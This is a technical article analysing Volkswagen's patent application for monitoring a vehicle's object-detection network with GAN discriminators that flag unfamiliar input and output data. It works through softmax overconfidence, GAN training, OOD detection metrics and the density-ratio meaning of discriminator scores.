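# Detecting unfamiliar input and output data of an automotive AI module with generative adversarial networks

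## The AI module, its training data and adversarial networks

An automated driving function, such as a parking assistant, relies on neural networks to turn sensor signals into a description of the surroundings. An AI module is a trained network that performs one task in the function, such as detecting objects. Developers train it on recorded data paired with the correct answers, called ground truth, which people usually supply as labels. The module is reliable only on data that resemble those recordings, and no set of recordings covers everything that can appear on a road. It is therefore useful to add a monitor, a separate component that checks the module's data while the car drives and reports unfamiliar data.

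In the patent application *Monitoring of an AI Module of a Vehicle Driving Function* (2022), Volkswagen proposed training generative adversarial networks (GANs) alongside the AI module to detect unfamiliar input and output data. A GAN pairs a generator, which makes artificial data, with a discriminator, which learns to tell those data from real ones. Only the discriminators go into the car, where each outputs a number that the application calls a "distance" between the current data and the training data. The application reports no experiments, so any judgement of the idea has to rely on research into related detectors, some of which use GANs quite differently.

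### From camera to steering

In the classical architecture, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a frame from a front camera is combined with readings from radar, lidar (a laser scanner) and other sensors, and a localisation layer works out where the car is on a map. In the perception stage that follows, an object-detecting AI module finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module then forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, a planning module generates a trajectory, and a control layer converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

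The AI module outputs far less data than it takes in. In Volkswagen's example, the output is a list of objects, each with a position, a relative speed and a type (vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist) stated as a probability. Scene recognition and prediction then use this list. If the module lists a deer as a car, prediction will forecast a car's motion, and planning will leave room for a car. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) identifies this propagation of errors from one stage to the next as a weakness of modular designs.

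A monitor would run in parallel with the AI module. Both receive the camera frame, and the monitor can also receive a copy of the object list (Volkswagen's most complete version has one discriminator for the input and two for the output). The monitor computes a distance score, which is higher for data less like the training data, and flags the data when the score exceeds a threshold, without correcting the object list.

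Not every new car has such a chain. Nebot and Berrio Perez date a decisive shift to 2024–2025, when end-to-end networks, which map sensor signals directly to driving actions, began to surpass modular systems in performance and comfort. An input monitor could work much as before in a car with a single network, but there would be no object list to check. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and applies it to systems that keep internal structure but are trained around the final driving behaviour. If perception remains a distinguishable stage, a monitor can still be connected to it.

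### Why a network can be sure that a deer is a car

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier trained on pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists. It may classify a deer as a car with high confidence. It cannot output "none of these" because its design assumes that every object belongs to one of its existing classes.

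The confidence figure comes from a formula called softmax. The network computes a raw score $s_k$ for each class $k$, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the raw scores for an object are 6 for car, 2 for truck, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist. Softmax gives "car" about 97%. Subtracting 10 from every score gives −4, −8, −9 and −10, so all four classes fit badly, but softmax still gives "car" about 97% because it depends only on the differences between the scores. The exponential also turns modest differences in score into probabilities close to 100%. A high percentage therefore means that "car" scored well above the other three classes, but the object may not be a car at all.

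Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) reached a similar result mathematically in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so if an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it ends up in a region where a single linear formula describes the network. From there, the gaps between the raw scores almost always grow with the factor, and the highest softmax output approaches 100%.

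The theorem does not quite cover the deer. Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale a camera frame without limit, and a deer on tarmac uses much the same range of colours as the training frames. The theorem does show that ordinary training gives these networks no mechanism for lowering confidence away from the data, so developers have to add one. Hein and colleagues did so for images with a training technique that enforces low confidence far from the training data, while *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates the original ones there. Both remedies change the classifier, whereas a monitor leaves it unchanged and computes a second number alongside it.

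### New objects, new conditions and broken sensors

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the developers drew the training data. Data unlikely to have come from it are called out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and all other data are in-distribution. OOD data arise on the road in three different ways.

The deer is a new object, like the kangaroos and road debris that Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) mention in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*. They call this change a semantic shift because the set of correct labels has changed. Fog is a new condition that changes how the pixels look but not the labels, since the cars in it are still cars. Li and colleagues call this a covariate shift. Some cases fall in between, such as a known type of vehicle with a large bullbar or an unusual trailer.

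A sensor fault also changes the pixels but not the labels, so *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) groups pixel-level faults with domain changes in its covariate category. Engineers have reason to keep them apart, because fog affects every camera and clears with the weather, while a dead pixel affects one camera until someone replaces it. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) puts faults such as dead pixels in a sensor layer, separate from the content of the scene, and *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) adds overexposure.

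The size of the unfamiliar content also matters. A distant deer 60 pixels wide and 80 high takes up about 0.2% of a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, while fog alters nearly all of it. A monitor that gives one score to the whole frame may well detect the fog but miss the deer, so good results on weather are weak evidence that the monitor can detect animals.

Unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. An object detector may work well in light fog that its monitor correctly flags as OOD. Dangerous input that looks familiar is more worrying. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* cites the rule that one should drive slowly near parked cars because a child may appear. Parked cars are ordinary in training data, so comparing a frame full of them with that data will not reveal the danger of a child who is out of view.

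### How a generative adversarial network works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* to produce realistic data, not to detect unfamiliar data.

The generator $G$ is a network that turns a random code $z$ into an artificial piece of data $G(z)$, such as a street scene. The code is a list of numbers drawn from a simple distribution. Nitsch and colleagues, for instance, used 100 numbers from a standard Gaussian. The space of possible codes is called the generator's latent space. The discriminator $D$ is a second network, which receives either a real frame or an artificial one and estimates the probability that the frame is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two networks to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve.

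One formula states both aims:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, taken over real data $x$ in the first term and over random codes $z$ in the second. The first term is high when $D$ gives real frames a value near 1, and the second is high when $D$ gives artificial frames a value near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximize $V$ and the generator to minimize it. For example, if $D$ gives one real frame 0.9 and one artificial frame 0.2, $V$ is about −0.33. If the generator improves until $D$ gives its frame 0.6, $V$ falls to about −1.02.

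Neither network can finish its training first, because each one's target depends on the other. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore alternate:

1. Draw a small batch of real data and a batch of random codes, and run the codes through the generator.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights slightly, in the direction that raises $V$. The generator stays fixed.
3. Draw new codes and adjust the generator's weights slightly, in the direction that lowers $V$. The discriminator stays fixed.
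4. Repeat, usually many thousands of times.

They allow several discriminator steps for each generator step but used one in their experiments. Step 3 also differs from the formula in practice. Early in training, the discriminator rejects artificial data with near-certainty, so the second term hardly changes when the generator does and provides almost no guidance. Training the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead solves this problem. According to the online textbook chapter *Generative Adversarial Networks*, from Dive into Deep Learning, this makes the correction 148 times stronger for an artificial sample with $D$ at about 0.7%.

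In theory, training ends when the generator's data have exactly the same distribution as the real data. The discriminator can then do no better than output ½ for every input, which is a problem if it is to be kept as a monitor. The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round. Neither condition holds in real training, and according to Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), GANs often oscillate between different kinds of output without converging.

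The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different codes to the same output. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common: the images differ a little and share the same colours, textures or subject. For example, a generator trained on half daytime and half night scenes might make perfect daytime scenes only. Dive into Deep Learning works through a two-cluster case of this kind. Against an optimal discriminator, the generator's loss is about 0.26 if it leaves out half the data and zero if it matches the data perfectly. The discriminator also gives the same output for everything the generator produces, so the resulting correction does not steer the generator toward the missing half. This is a problem for a monitor because the discriminator has been trained on a narrow range of fakes, and its response to anything else is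 largely accidental.

### Scoring a monitor on ten frames

Researchers compare monitors using a few measures, which can be defined with an example of ten frames. Four of the frames are out-of-distribution (OOD) and six are in-distribution. The scores below are invented.

| Frame | Kind | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Deer on the road | OOD | 0.93 |
| Overexposed image | OOD | 0.88 |
| Wet road at dusk | in-distribution | 0.74 |
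| Dense fog | OOD | 0.69 |
| Crowded junction | in-distribution | 0.55 |
| Tunnel exit | in-distribution | 0.47 |
| Mattress in the lane | OOD | 0.41 |
| Suburban street | in-distribution | 0.33 |
| Car park | in-distribution | 0.21 |
| Empty motorway | in-distribution | 0.12 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the monitor flags the top four frames. The detection rate, the share of OOD data that it flags, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false alarm rate, the share of in-distribution data that it flags, is 1 out of 6, or about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 flags the mattress as well and raises the detection rate to 100%, but it also flags the junction and the tunnel exit, which raises the false alarm rate to 50%.

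AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD frame gets a higher score than a random in-distribution frame, so it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Pairing each of the table's four OOD frames with each of its six in-distribution frames gives 24 pairs. The deer and the overexposed image each score higher than all six in-distribution frames, the fog scores higher than five, and the mattress scores higher than three. The OOD frame therefore has the higher score in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

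AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) depends on precision, the share of flagged frames that are OOD. From the top of the table down, the precision at each OOD frame is 1 of 1, 2 of 2, 3 of 4 and 4 of 7. Averaging these values, a common way to compute the area, gives 0.83, which is close to the AUROC here by coincidence. Random scoring would give about 0.4, the share of OOD frames in the table. Nitsch and colleagues call this version AUPR-out and also report AUPR-in, which treats the in-distribution frames as the ones to find. Calculated from the bottom of the table up, AUPR-in is 0.90, and random scoring would give about 0.6. Both figures come from the same ten scores, so an AUPR means little unless the reader knows which version it is and what share of the test data is OOD.

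The mix of frames matters even more on the road, where OOD frames are presumably far rarer than four in ten. If one frame in a thousand were OOD, and the monitor still flagged 75% of OOD frames and 17% of the others, its AUROC would not change, but only about one flagged frame in 220 would be OOD.

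## Volkswagen's monitor with three discriminators

Volkswagen's application, *Monitoring of an AI Module of a Vehicle Driving Function*, appeared on 13 October 2022 as US publication 2022/0324470. The text appears to be translated from German, because its reference signs abbreviate German words (KI for the AI module, ÜW for the monitoring unit).

The patent office may still refuse a published application. In November 2025, the patent listing *Peter SCHLICHT*, which covers one of the inventors, included Volkswagen's application among his applications but not among his eight granted patents. This is only weak evidence of its current status, because the newest grant in the listing dates from May 2024 and the listing does not separate pending applications from abandoned ones.

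Volkswagen cancelled the first eight claims, which leaves claims 9 to 17. Claims 9 to 14 cover a monitor for the AI module's input alone, and claims 15 to 17 cover the full version with three GANs. The claims, which define what a patent would protect, do not always match the description, which explains how the monitor works.

### One GAN for each kind of training data

Training an AI module already involves three kinds of data: the recorded inputs, the module's outputs and the ground truth. Volkswagen trains a separate GAN on each.

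| GAN | Real examples in training | False examples in training | What its discriminator receives in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Recorded sensor data | Artificial sensor data | Current sensor data |
| Output | The AI module's outputs for the recorded data | Artificial outputs | The AI module's current output |
| Ground truth | Correct answers for the recorded data | Artificial answers | The AI module's current output |

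Volkswagen describes how the data flow but prescribes no order of steps. For an object detector, one round of training could go as follows:

1. A recorded frame goes to the AI module, which outputs an object list. The same frame goes to the input discriminator as a real example.
2. The difference between the object list and the ground truth gives the AI module's own loss, which adjusts the module.
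3. The object list goes to the output discriminator as a real example, and the ground truth goes to the ground-truth discriminator as another.
4. Each of the three generators takes codes from its own source and produces a false example for its own discriminator.
5. Each discriminator outputs a distance. A separate loss, calculated from that distance, adjusts the generator and discriminator of that GAN.

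In the description, none of the four losses is passed from one part to another, so the monitor does not influence what the AI module learns. Claim 15 contradicts this, because one of its steps trains the AI module on false outputs from a generator. Taken literally, this step would train an object detector on invented object lists. It is probably a drafting error, since the next step trains the second monitoring module on the same data.

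Only the output GAN depends on the AI module. The recordings and the ground truth exist before training starts, so developers could train the other two GANs at any time and keep them when they retrain the module on the same data. The module's outputs change as it learns. In the first rounds its object lists are close to random, yet the output discriminator receives them as real examples. Volkswagen does not mention this problem, but developers would presumably have to finish training the discriminator on the outputs of the finished module, or it might accept early mistakes as typical.

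Volkswagen says that training the GANs in parallel with the module takes no "significant additional technical effort" and could save a good deal compared with known solutions, but it gives no figures. The saving in data is plausible, because the discriminators reuse the developers' existing recordings and labels, and nobody needs to collect examples of unfamiliar situations. The saving in effort is harder to believe. If every generator is a neural network, developers must train seven networks instead of one for the full version, and six of them belong to GANs, which often oscillate or lose variety during training.

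### Where the latent space is

Each generator takes its codes from what Volkswagen calls a "background data source" or "latent space". The discriminators receive only finished data, such as a camera frame or an object list, and output a score directly. The monitor therefore doesn't measure distances in the latent space, unlike other detectors that compare codes there.

Volkswagen's design cannot place a new camera frame in the latent space because it has no encoder, which is a network that converts data into codes. The car does not carry the generators either, so the latent spaces are used only during training.

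*EP 3640857 B1*, which the European Patent Office granted in May 2024, covers another GAN-based vehicle monitor, but this one includes an encoder that receives data from the vehicle's sensors. It computes its anomaly score from the output of the encoder, the generator or the discriminator, or from a combination of them. Good results for a detector of that kind would not show that Volkswagen's works, because Volkswagen's uses only the discriminator's output.

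### Three scores and three thresholds

Four networks run in the car: the AI module and the three discriminators. Writing $d$ for each distance score and $S$ for its threshold, Volkswagen's rules are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
d_{\text{IN}} \le S_{\text{IN}} &: \text{input known}, & d_{\text{IN}} > S_{\text{IN}} &: \text{input unknown}\\
d_{\text{OUT}} \le S_{\text{OUT}} &: \text{output real}, & d_{\text{OUT}} > S_{\text{OUT}} &: \text{output unknown}\\
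d_{\text{GT}} \le S_{\text{GT}} &: \text{output real}, & d_{\text{GT}} > S_{\text{GT}} &: \text{output unknown}
\end{aligned}
$$

A score exactly at the threshold counts as familiar. The third rule is printed with "OUT", the symbol for the module's output, in place of $S_{\text{GT}}$. This is evidently a misprint, since the sentence introducing the rules defines $S_{\text{GT}}$ as a threshold.

The second and third rules classify the same output and can disagree. Volkswagen gives no rule for combining them, so an output can be both "real" and "unknown".

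The word "real" is also too strong for what the ground-truth discriminator can check. Nobody has labelled the current frame, so the discriminator can only compare the module's output with the kind of labels that people gave the training data. If the module mistakes a deer for a car and lists one car 40 metres ahead, the output will still look ordinary, because it resembles thousands of those labels.

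Volkswagen's example driving function is a parking assistant. Cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors supply the input, and the AI module recognises other vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs, trees and kerbstones.

Volkswagen does not trace a particular manoeuvre through the monitor, so this example is invented. Suppose the car is reversing towards a shopping trolley, and the training data contained no trolleys. The module lists the trolley as a pedestrian standing two metres behind the car. With all three thresholds at 0.60, the scores might be 0.81 for the input, 0.35 for the output against the training outputs and 0.42 for the output against the ground truth. The monitor then flags the input and accepts the output. The wrong label does no harm here, since the car should stop for either.

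Now suppose the module misses the trolley and lists nothing behind the car. An empty space is even more common than a pedestrian, so both output scores could again be low. The flags would then be the same as before, but the car would reverse into the trolley unless something else stopped it.

Volkswagen also mentions applying the design to a lane recognition module. The driving function can merge that module's results with the object list to work out which lane each object is in. For lane recognition, the two discriminators on the output side would learn typical lane layouts. Neither module's monitor would check for errors in assigning cars to lanes, because the assignment happens after both modules.

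### Eight patterns of flags

Each of the three scores can be above its threshold or not, which gives eight patterns. Volkswagen explicitly describes only one combination of flags, in which an untrained situation at the input leads to an output that is also unlike the training data, and both output scores show this. The pattern with no flags follows directly from the rules. The other six interpretations below are inferences from how the discriminators learn.

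| Input | Output against training outputs | Output against ground truth | Possible reading | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | Familiar situation and familiar output | The three rules |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged | The module repeats an error that it also made in training | Inference |
| Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged | The output is new for this module but resembles correct answers | Inference |
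| Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged | The module has a fault, or the input discriminator missed something | Inference |
| Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | The module copes with the new input, or makes an ordinary-looking mistake | Inference |
| Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged | The new input triggers an error known from training | Inference |
| Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged | The module may be generalising to the new input | Inference |
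| Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | An untrained situation has affected the output as well | Volkswagen's description |

Volkswagen recommends looking at the relation between the two output scores because it can "potentially" show how well the AI module generalises, that is, how well it handles data it was not trained on. Volkswagen does not explain which combination of scores would indicate good generalisation.

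Suppose the AI module still splits articulated lorries in two after training, listing the tractor unit and the trailer as separate vehicles. The output discriminator has received many such lists as real examples, while the ground truth lists a single lorry each time. When the car meets another lorry and the module splits it again, the output score should stay low and the ground-truth score should rise. This warning would be useful because the input is familiar, so the input discriminator should not flag it. But the warning depends on the module making the same error often enough on its own training data, and a well-trained module makes few such errors.

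The opposite difference could arise with crowds. The labels might include groups of fifteen pedestrians, while the module rarely found more than six of them during training. If it now lists twelve, the output discriminator may flag the list and the ground-truth discriminator may accept it. The module may have generalised well and found people it would usually miss, or it may have listed several people twice. Either list would resemble the labels for a crowd, so the scores cannot show which of these happened.

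The ground-truth score might also be high because human labels and the AI module's outputs differ in format. A label normally gives an object's type with certainty, such as 100% cyclist, while the module outputs probabilities, such as 83% cyclist, 12% pedestrian and 5% vehicle. In training, the ground-truth discriminator receives only labels as real examples, but in the car it receives the module's probabilities, so it could flag every output for this difference alone. Developers could keep only the most probable type before scoring, but this would remove the module's uncertainty from the discriminator's input. Volkswagen describes no such conversion. Without one, the pattern that seems to indicate a repeated error might result only from the difference in format.

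When both output scores are high and the input score is low, a computing fault may have made the module produce nonsense from an ordinary frame. Another possibility is that the deer is too small to change the input score much but still disrupts the object list. The output discriminators would then detect a problem that the input discriminator missed, which is perhaps the best reason to have them. However, they can only do this if the object list looks unusual. If the module lists the deer as a car with high confidence, the list looks normal and all three scores may stay low.

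None of the patterns shows whether the output belongs to the input, because each discriminator in the description receives only one of the two. Claim 9 is worded more loosely and describes feeding the real input "in parallel with the generated output signals to the discriminator", which could mean that a single discriminator receives both. A discriminator trained on matching pairs would be a different design, and the description doesn't explain how to train one.

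### Smaller versions and other sources of false data

The simplest version has only the input discriminator, so two networks run in the car instead of four. Volkswagen accepts that this reduces performance, and elsewhere in the description it says that input data alone is not enough to judge how an AI module behaves. Claims 9 and 12 still cover an input monitor by itself, presumably because a claim with fewer parts covers more products.

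A middle version keeps the input discriminator and drops one of the other two. Volkswagen allows this to save computing time or when the AI module is extremely well trained. The second condition makes sense because, if the module's outputs closely match the ground truth, the output GAN and the ground-truth GAN learn from nearly the same real examples, and their discriminators should give similar scores.

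Volkswagen does not say whether developers should drop the ground-truth discriminator or the output discriminator. Developers can keep the ground-truth discriminator when they retrain the AI module on the same labels. They have to retrain the output discriminator each time, but it learns from data in the format it will receive in the car. Dropping either one leaves four patterns of flags and removes the comparison that might reveal a repeated error. Under claim 15, dropping one would not reduce training, because the claim requires training all three GANs even if the car then uses only one discriminator for the output.

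Volkswagen also allows the false data to come from a simulation or an internet image search instead of a neural network. An image search has no weights to adjust in response to the discriminator, so the discriminator would then be an ordinary classifier that separates the training data from a fixed collection of other pictures. What it learned would depend on which pictures were chosen.

An image search could supply pictures of deer, mattresses and shopping trolleys, which a generator trained to imitate the recordings is unlikely to produce. It could also return ordinary streets, which would train the discriminator to reject scenes that the AI module handles well. With simulated images, the discriminator might learn to detect the look of computer graphics, which would do little to help it recognise unfamiliar frames from a real camera.

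For the other two GANs, a simulation has a clear advantage over pictures from the internet because it stores the position and speed of every simulated object and can therefore produce false object lists directly. An object detector or a human labeller would first have to process the pictures.

### What the application leaves open

Volkswagen gives no formula for the distance. It says that the discriminator learns to separate typical from atypical data, and it interprets the resulting measure as a distance to the real data. Even if that interpretation holds, an implementer still has to choose the direction of the score, because Volkswagen describes the distance in two ways. In the passages on training, it is the degree to which a false example belongs with the other generated data, while in the passages on operation, it is how far the current input is from known situations.

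The discriminator of Goodfellow and colleagues outputs a probability $D(x)$ that the data are real, so a distance score would have to rise as $D(x)$ falls. Two candidates are $1 - D(x)$ and $-\ln D(x)$. For a frame with $D(x) = 0.5$, the first gives 0.50 and the second about 0.69. For a frame with $D(x) = 0.05$, they give 0.95 and about 3.0. Both formulas rank the frames in the same order, but with a threshold of 0.60, $1 - D(x)$ flags only the frame with $D(x) = 0.05$, while $-\ln D(x)$ flags both.

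Volkswagen gives neither values for the thresholds nor a method for choosing them. This also affects the eight patterns, because if $S_{\text{OUT}}$ is stricter than $S_{\text{GT}}$, the two output scores will often disagree for that reason alone.

The rules only assign the labels "known", "real" and "unknown". Volkswagen does not specify whether the car should then slow down, stop, ask the driver to take over or ignore the object list. The monitor in the European patent at least generates a signal that indicates an anomalous scenario. Volkswagen does mention that its monitor can find corner cases, which are rare situations that the developers did not consider when they produced the training data. To collect them, a car could record the flagged frames for later training without changing how it drives.

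Volkswagen reports no experiments, so its statement that the input monitor performs less well on its own is only an expectation, though perhaps a reasonable one. Volkswagen also does not report the discriminators' computing time.

Anyone testing the design would also have to decide what counts as one piece of data. The parking assistant has four types of sensor, and the description does not specify whether the input discriminator scores them together or separately. It could score whole frames or regions within them, and each score could cover a single moment or several seconds. A deer that has little effect on the score for a whole frame might have a large effect on the score for a small region, so two engineers could both follow the application and build monitors with quite different detection rates.

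## What a discriminator's score measures

In GAN theory, a fully trained discriminator compares how common a piece of data is among the real examples with how common it is among the generator's fakes, so its score depends on the generator as much as on the training data. Volkswagen instead interprets each discriminator's output as a distance to the training data.

### The best possible discriminator

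Goodfellow and colleagues derived what the best possible discriminator outputs when the generator stays fixed. Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the probability density of the real data at $x$, which is high where real data are common, and let $p_g(x)$ be the density of the generator's data. The training objective then becomes one integral over all possible data:

$$V = \int \big[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\ln D(x) + p_g(x)\ln(1-D(x)) \,\big]\, dx$$

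An unlimited discriminator can output a different value at every $x$, so it can maximise the bracket at each $x$ separately. The slope of the bracket with respect to $D$ is $p_{\text{data}}/D - p_g/(1-D)$. It is positive for small $D$, negative for large $D$, and zero at exactly one value:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

Suppose frames of wet roads at dusk are three times as common in the recordings as among the fakes. The best discriminator gives such a frame a score of 0.75. If the generator improves and produces these frames as often as they occur in the recordings, the score falls to 0.5, although neither the frame nor the recordings have changed.

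The logarithm of the odds shows what the score contains:

$$\ln\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

This value, called the logit, is the logarithm of a density ratio and does not measure how far $x$ is from the nearest training example.

A discriminator's score $D(x)$ is the probability that an image came from the training data rather than from the generator, assuming that it came from one of the two and that both were equally likely beforehand. A frame from a moving car comes from neither. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) gives the common reading, which leaves out the generator and describes $D(x)$ as the probability that an image comes from the training distribution, with a low value indicating an outlier. Developers still use the score to detect outliers. For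 example, *SAGEGAN* (2026), a malware detector, subtracts the discriminator's logit from a reconstruction error, so inputs with a low logit get a higher anomaly score.

### Perfect fakes and empty regions

With a perfect generator, the densities of real and generated frames are equal, so every training-like frame gets a score of 0.5. A monitor could still work if unfamiliar frames got a different score, but the training objective doesn't ensure that they will.

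A frame with a deer is practically absent from both the recordings and the fakes, so the formula divides zero by zero. Goodfellow and colleagues state in their proof that the discriminator "does not need to be defined" where neither distribution has data. Every term in the training objective comes from a real or fake example, so the objective stays the same whatever $D$ outputs for the deer. A trained network still outputs a value for the deer, which depends on its architecture, its initial weights and what it learned from other frames, so two equally well-trained discriminators could give the same deer 0.9 and 0.1.

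If the density of deer frames is tiny rather than zero, the ratio exists, but a finite set of recordings without deer cannot determine it. *Quantum enhanced ensemble GANs for anomaly detection in continuous biomanufacturing* (2025) describes the same limitation in a factory setting, where a single discriminator learns the boundary between normal data and the particular false data of one generator.

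Scores can also depend on irrelevant features of familiar data. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) used the discriminator of StyleGAN3, an image-generating GAN, to score a large set of face photographs. The scores rose linearly with brightness, and the lowest-scoring images were all dark, although bright pictures were not especially common in the set. Pink hair was uncommon, yet it appeared in many of the 100 top-scoring images. One possible explanation, based on the density ratio, is that the generator produces pink hair even more rarely than it occurs in the photographs. In a car, a similar dependence on brightness could raise the distance scores of night frames, however many of them the developers had recorded.

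### An example with single numbers

The effect of the generator is easiest to see when each piece of data is a single number. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 95% of them lie between −2 and 2, and only one in 16,000 or so lies beyond 4 on either side. The generator also produces normally distributed numbers with mean 0, but with standard deviation $\sigma$. Dividing the densities gives:

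$$\ln\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \ln\sigma - \frac{x^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

| Generator's standard deviation | $D^*$ at $x=0$ | $D^*$ at $x=2$ | $D^*$ at $x=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.995 | above 0.999 |

When the generator's numbers have a standard deviation of 2, the discriminator works as Volkswagen intends. If the distance score is $1 - D$ and the threshold is 0.60, the monitor flags everything beyond about 1.7 on either side, including roughly 9% of the training data. Nearly 5% of the generator's numbers lie beyond 4, so the discriminator has plenty of false examples there to learn from.

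The differences shrink as the generator approaches the training distribution, and they disappear at a standard deviation of 1. Developers who stop training when the generator's images look most realistic may therefore get a worse monitor.

If the generator's standard deviation is 0.5, the discriminator scores outliers as more real than typical data. The same threshold now flags only numbers between about −0.44 and 0.44, which make up a third of the training data and include no outliers. Partial mode collapse can produce a generator this narrow.

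A generator with the right spread but the wrong centre causes another error. If its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1, $D^*$ is 0.99 at −4 and 0.03 at 4, although both points are equally far from the centre of the training data.

### False data from a known distribution

The score is easier to interpret when developers choose the false data themselves. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) assumed a reference distribution that the developer knows and can sample from. A classifier learns to separate the training data from these samples. If the reference is uniform, $p_g$ is constant, and the optimal score depends only on the density of the training data. Every cut-off on the score then corresponds to a cut-off on that density, and the region above the cut-off is called a density level set.

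For the normally distributed training data, the reference could be uniform between −5 and 5, with a density of 0.1. The best discriminator then outputs 0.80 at 0, 0.35 at 2 and 0.001 at 4, which ranks the three points correctly by training density. Its output crosses 0.5 at about ±1.66, where the training data also have a density of 0.1, so a boundary at 0.5 excludes 10% of the training data. Steinwart and colleagues showed that this boundary depends on the ratio of real to false examples. With ten real examples for every false one, it moves to about ±2.72 and excludes less than 1% of the training data.

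A frame with a low density can still be close to the training data. If one recording in 10,000 shows a snowy road, such frames have a low density even though the training data contains nearly identical ones. Steinwart and colleagues also stress that the reference distribution and the density level together define what counts as an anomaly, and warn that sampling false data from something other than the reference distribution may lead to poor learning. A GAN's generator does not provide a fixed reference distribution, because its output keeps moving towards the training data as it learns.

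Images raise a further problem because a discriminator may be able to tell them from uniform random noise without learning much about their content. The hardest real data that Steinwart and colleagues tested had 12 features, computed from the hourly network traffic of one computer over 16 months. Their classifier did about as well as a mixture of normal distributions and clearly better than two other methods at nearly all density levels. A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 6.2 million values, and drawing each of them uniformly at random produces static. A discriminator could reject static just by checking that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, but a frame with a deer would pass this check.

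Scoring data by the density of the training data alone, without any false data, would not obviously work better. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) lists the belief that OOD data should have a lower density as one of its falsehoods and defends the ratio between the densities of two datasets as a principled measure. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) computed densities from GAN generators and found that a generator trained on birds assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to test images of birds. Images of a single colour also got high likelihoods, so an overexposed, almost white camera frame might get one too.

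*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) explains that a discriminator estimating this ratio is already optimal when the OOD data it receives in use come from the same distribution as its false training data. For other OOD data, its performance depends heavily on the false data used in training. In a GAN, a generator trained to imitate the recordings produces these data.

### A critic that can measure distance

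A Wasserstein GAN comes closer to an actual distance. Its discriminator, usually called a critic, outputs any number instead of a probability and has to obey a Lipschitz constraint:

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le \|x-y\|$$

The right-hand side is the Euclidean distance between two inputs. For images, this is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixel values. If two frames are 3 units apart, their scores can differ by at most 3. Without the constraint, the critic could widen the gap between its scores for real and false data indefinitely by scaling up all its outputs.

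Training maximises the average score of the false data minus the average score of the real data. Many descriptions reverse the sign, so that real data score higher. The largest possible value of this difference is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance compares two whole distributions, but a monitor needs a distance for a single frame.

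Lunz, Öktem and Schönlieb (2018), in *Adversarial Regularizers in Inverse Problems*, found conditions under which the critic provides one. They wanted to remove noise from photographs and computed tomography scans, so their real examples were clean images and their false examples were noisy ones, with no generator involved. They made two assumptions:

1. All real images lie on a set $\mathcal{M}$, the data manifold. One can picture it as a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images.
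2. Moving every false image to the nearest point on $\mathcal{M}$ produces exactly the distribution of the real images.

Under these assumptions, the distance to the manifold is an optimal critic:

$$d_{\mathcal{M}}(x) = \min_{y \in \mathcal{M}} \|x-y\|$$

In the proof, the second assumption makes the average score of the real images equal to the average score of the false images after each false image has moved to its nearest point on $\mathcal{M}$. The gap is therefore the average change in score along these moves. The Lipschitz constraint limits each change to the length of the move, which is the false image's distance to $\mathcal{M}$. The function $d_{\mathcal{M}}$ reaches this limit because it is zero on $\mathcal{M}$ and equals the length of the move at the false image.

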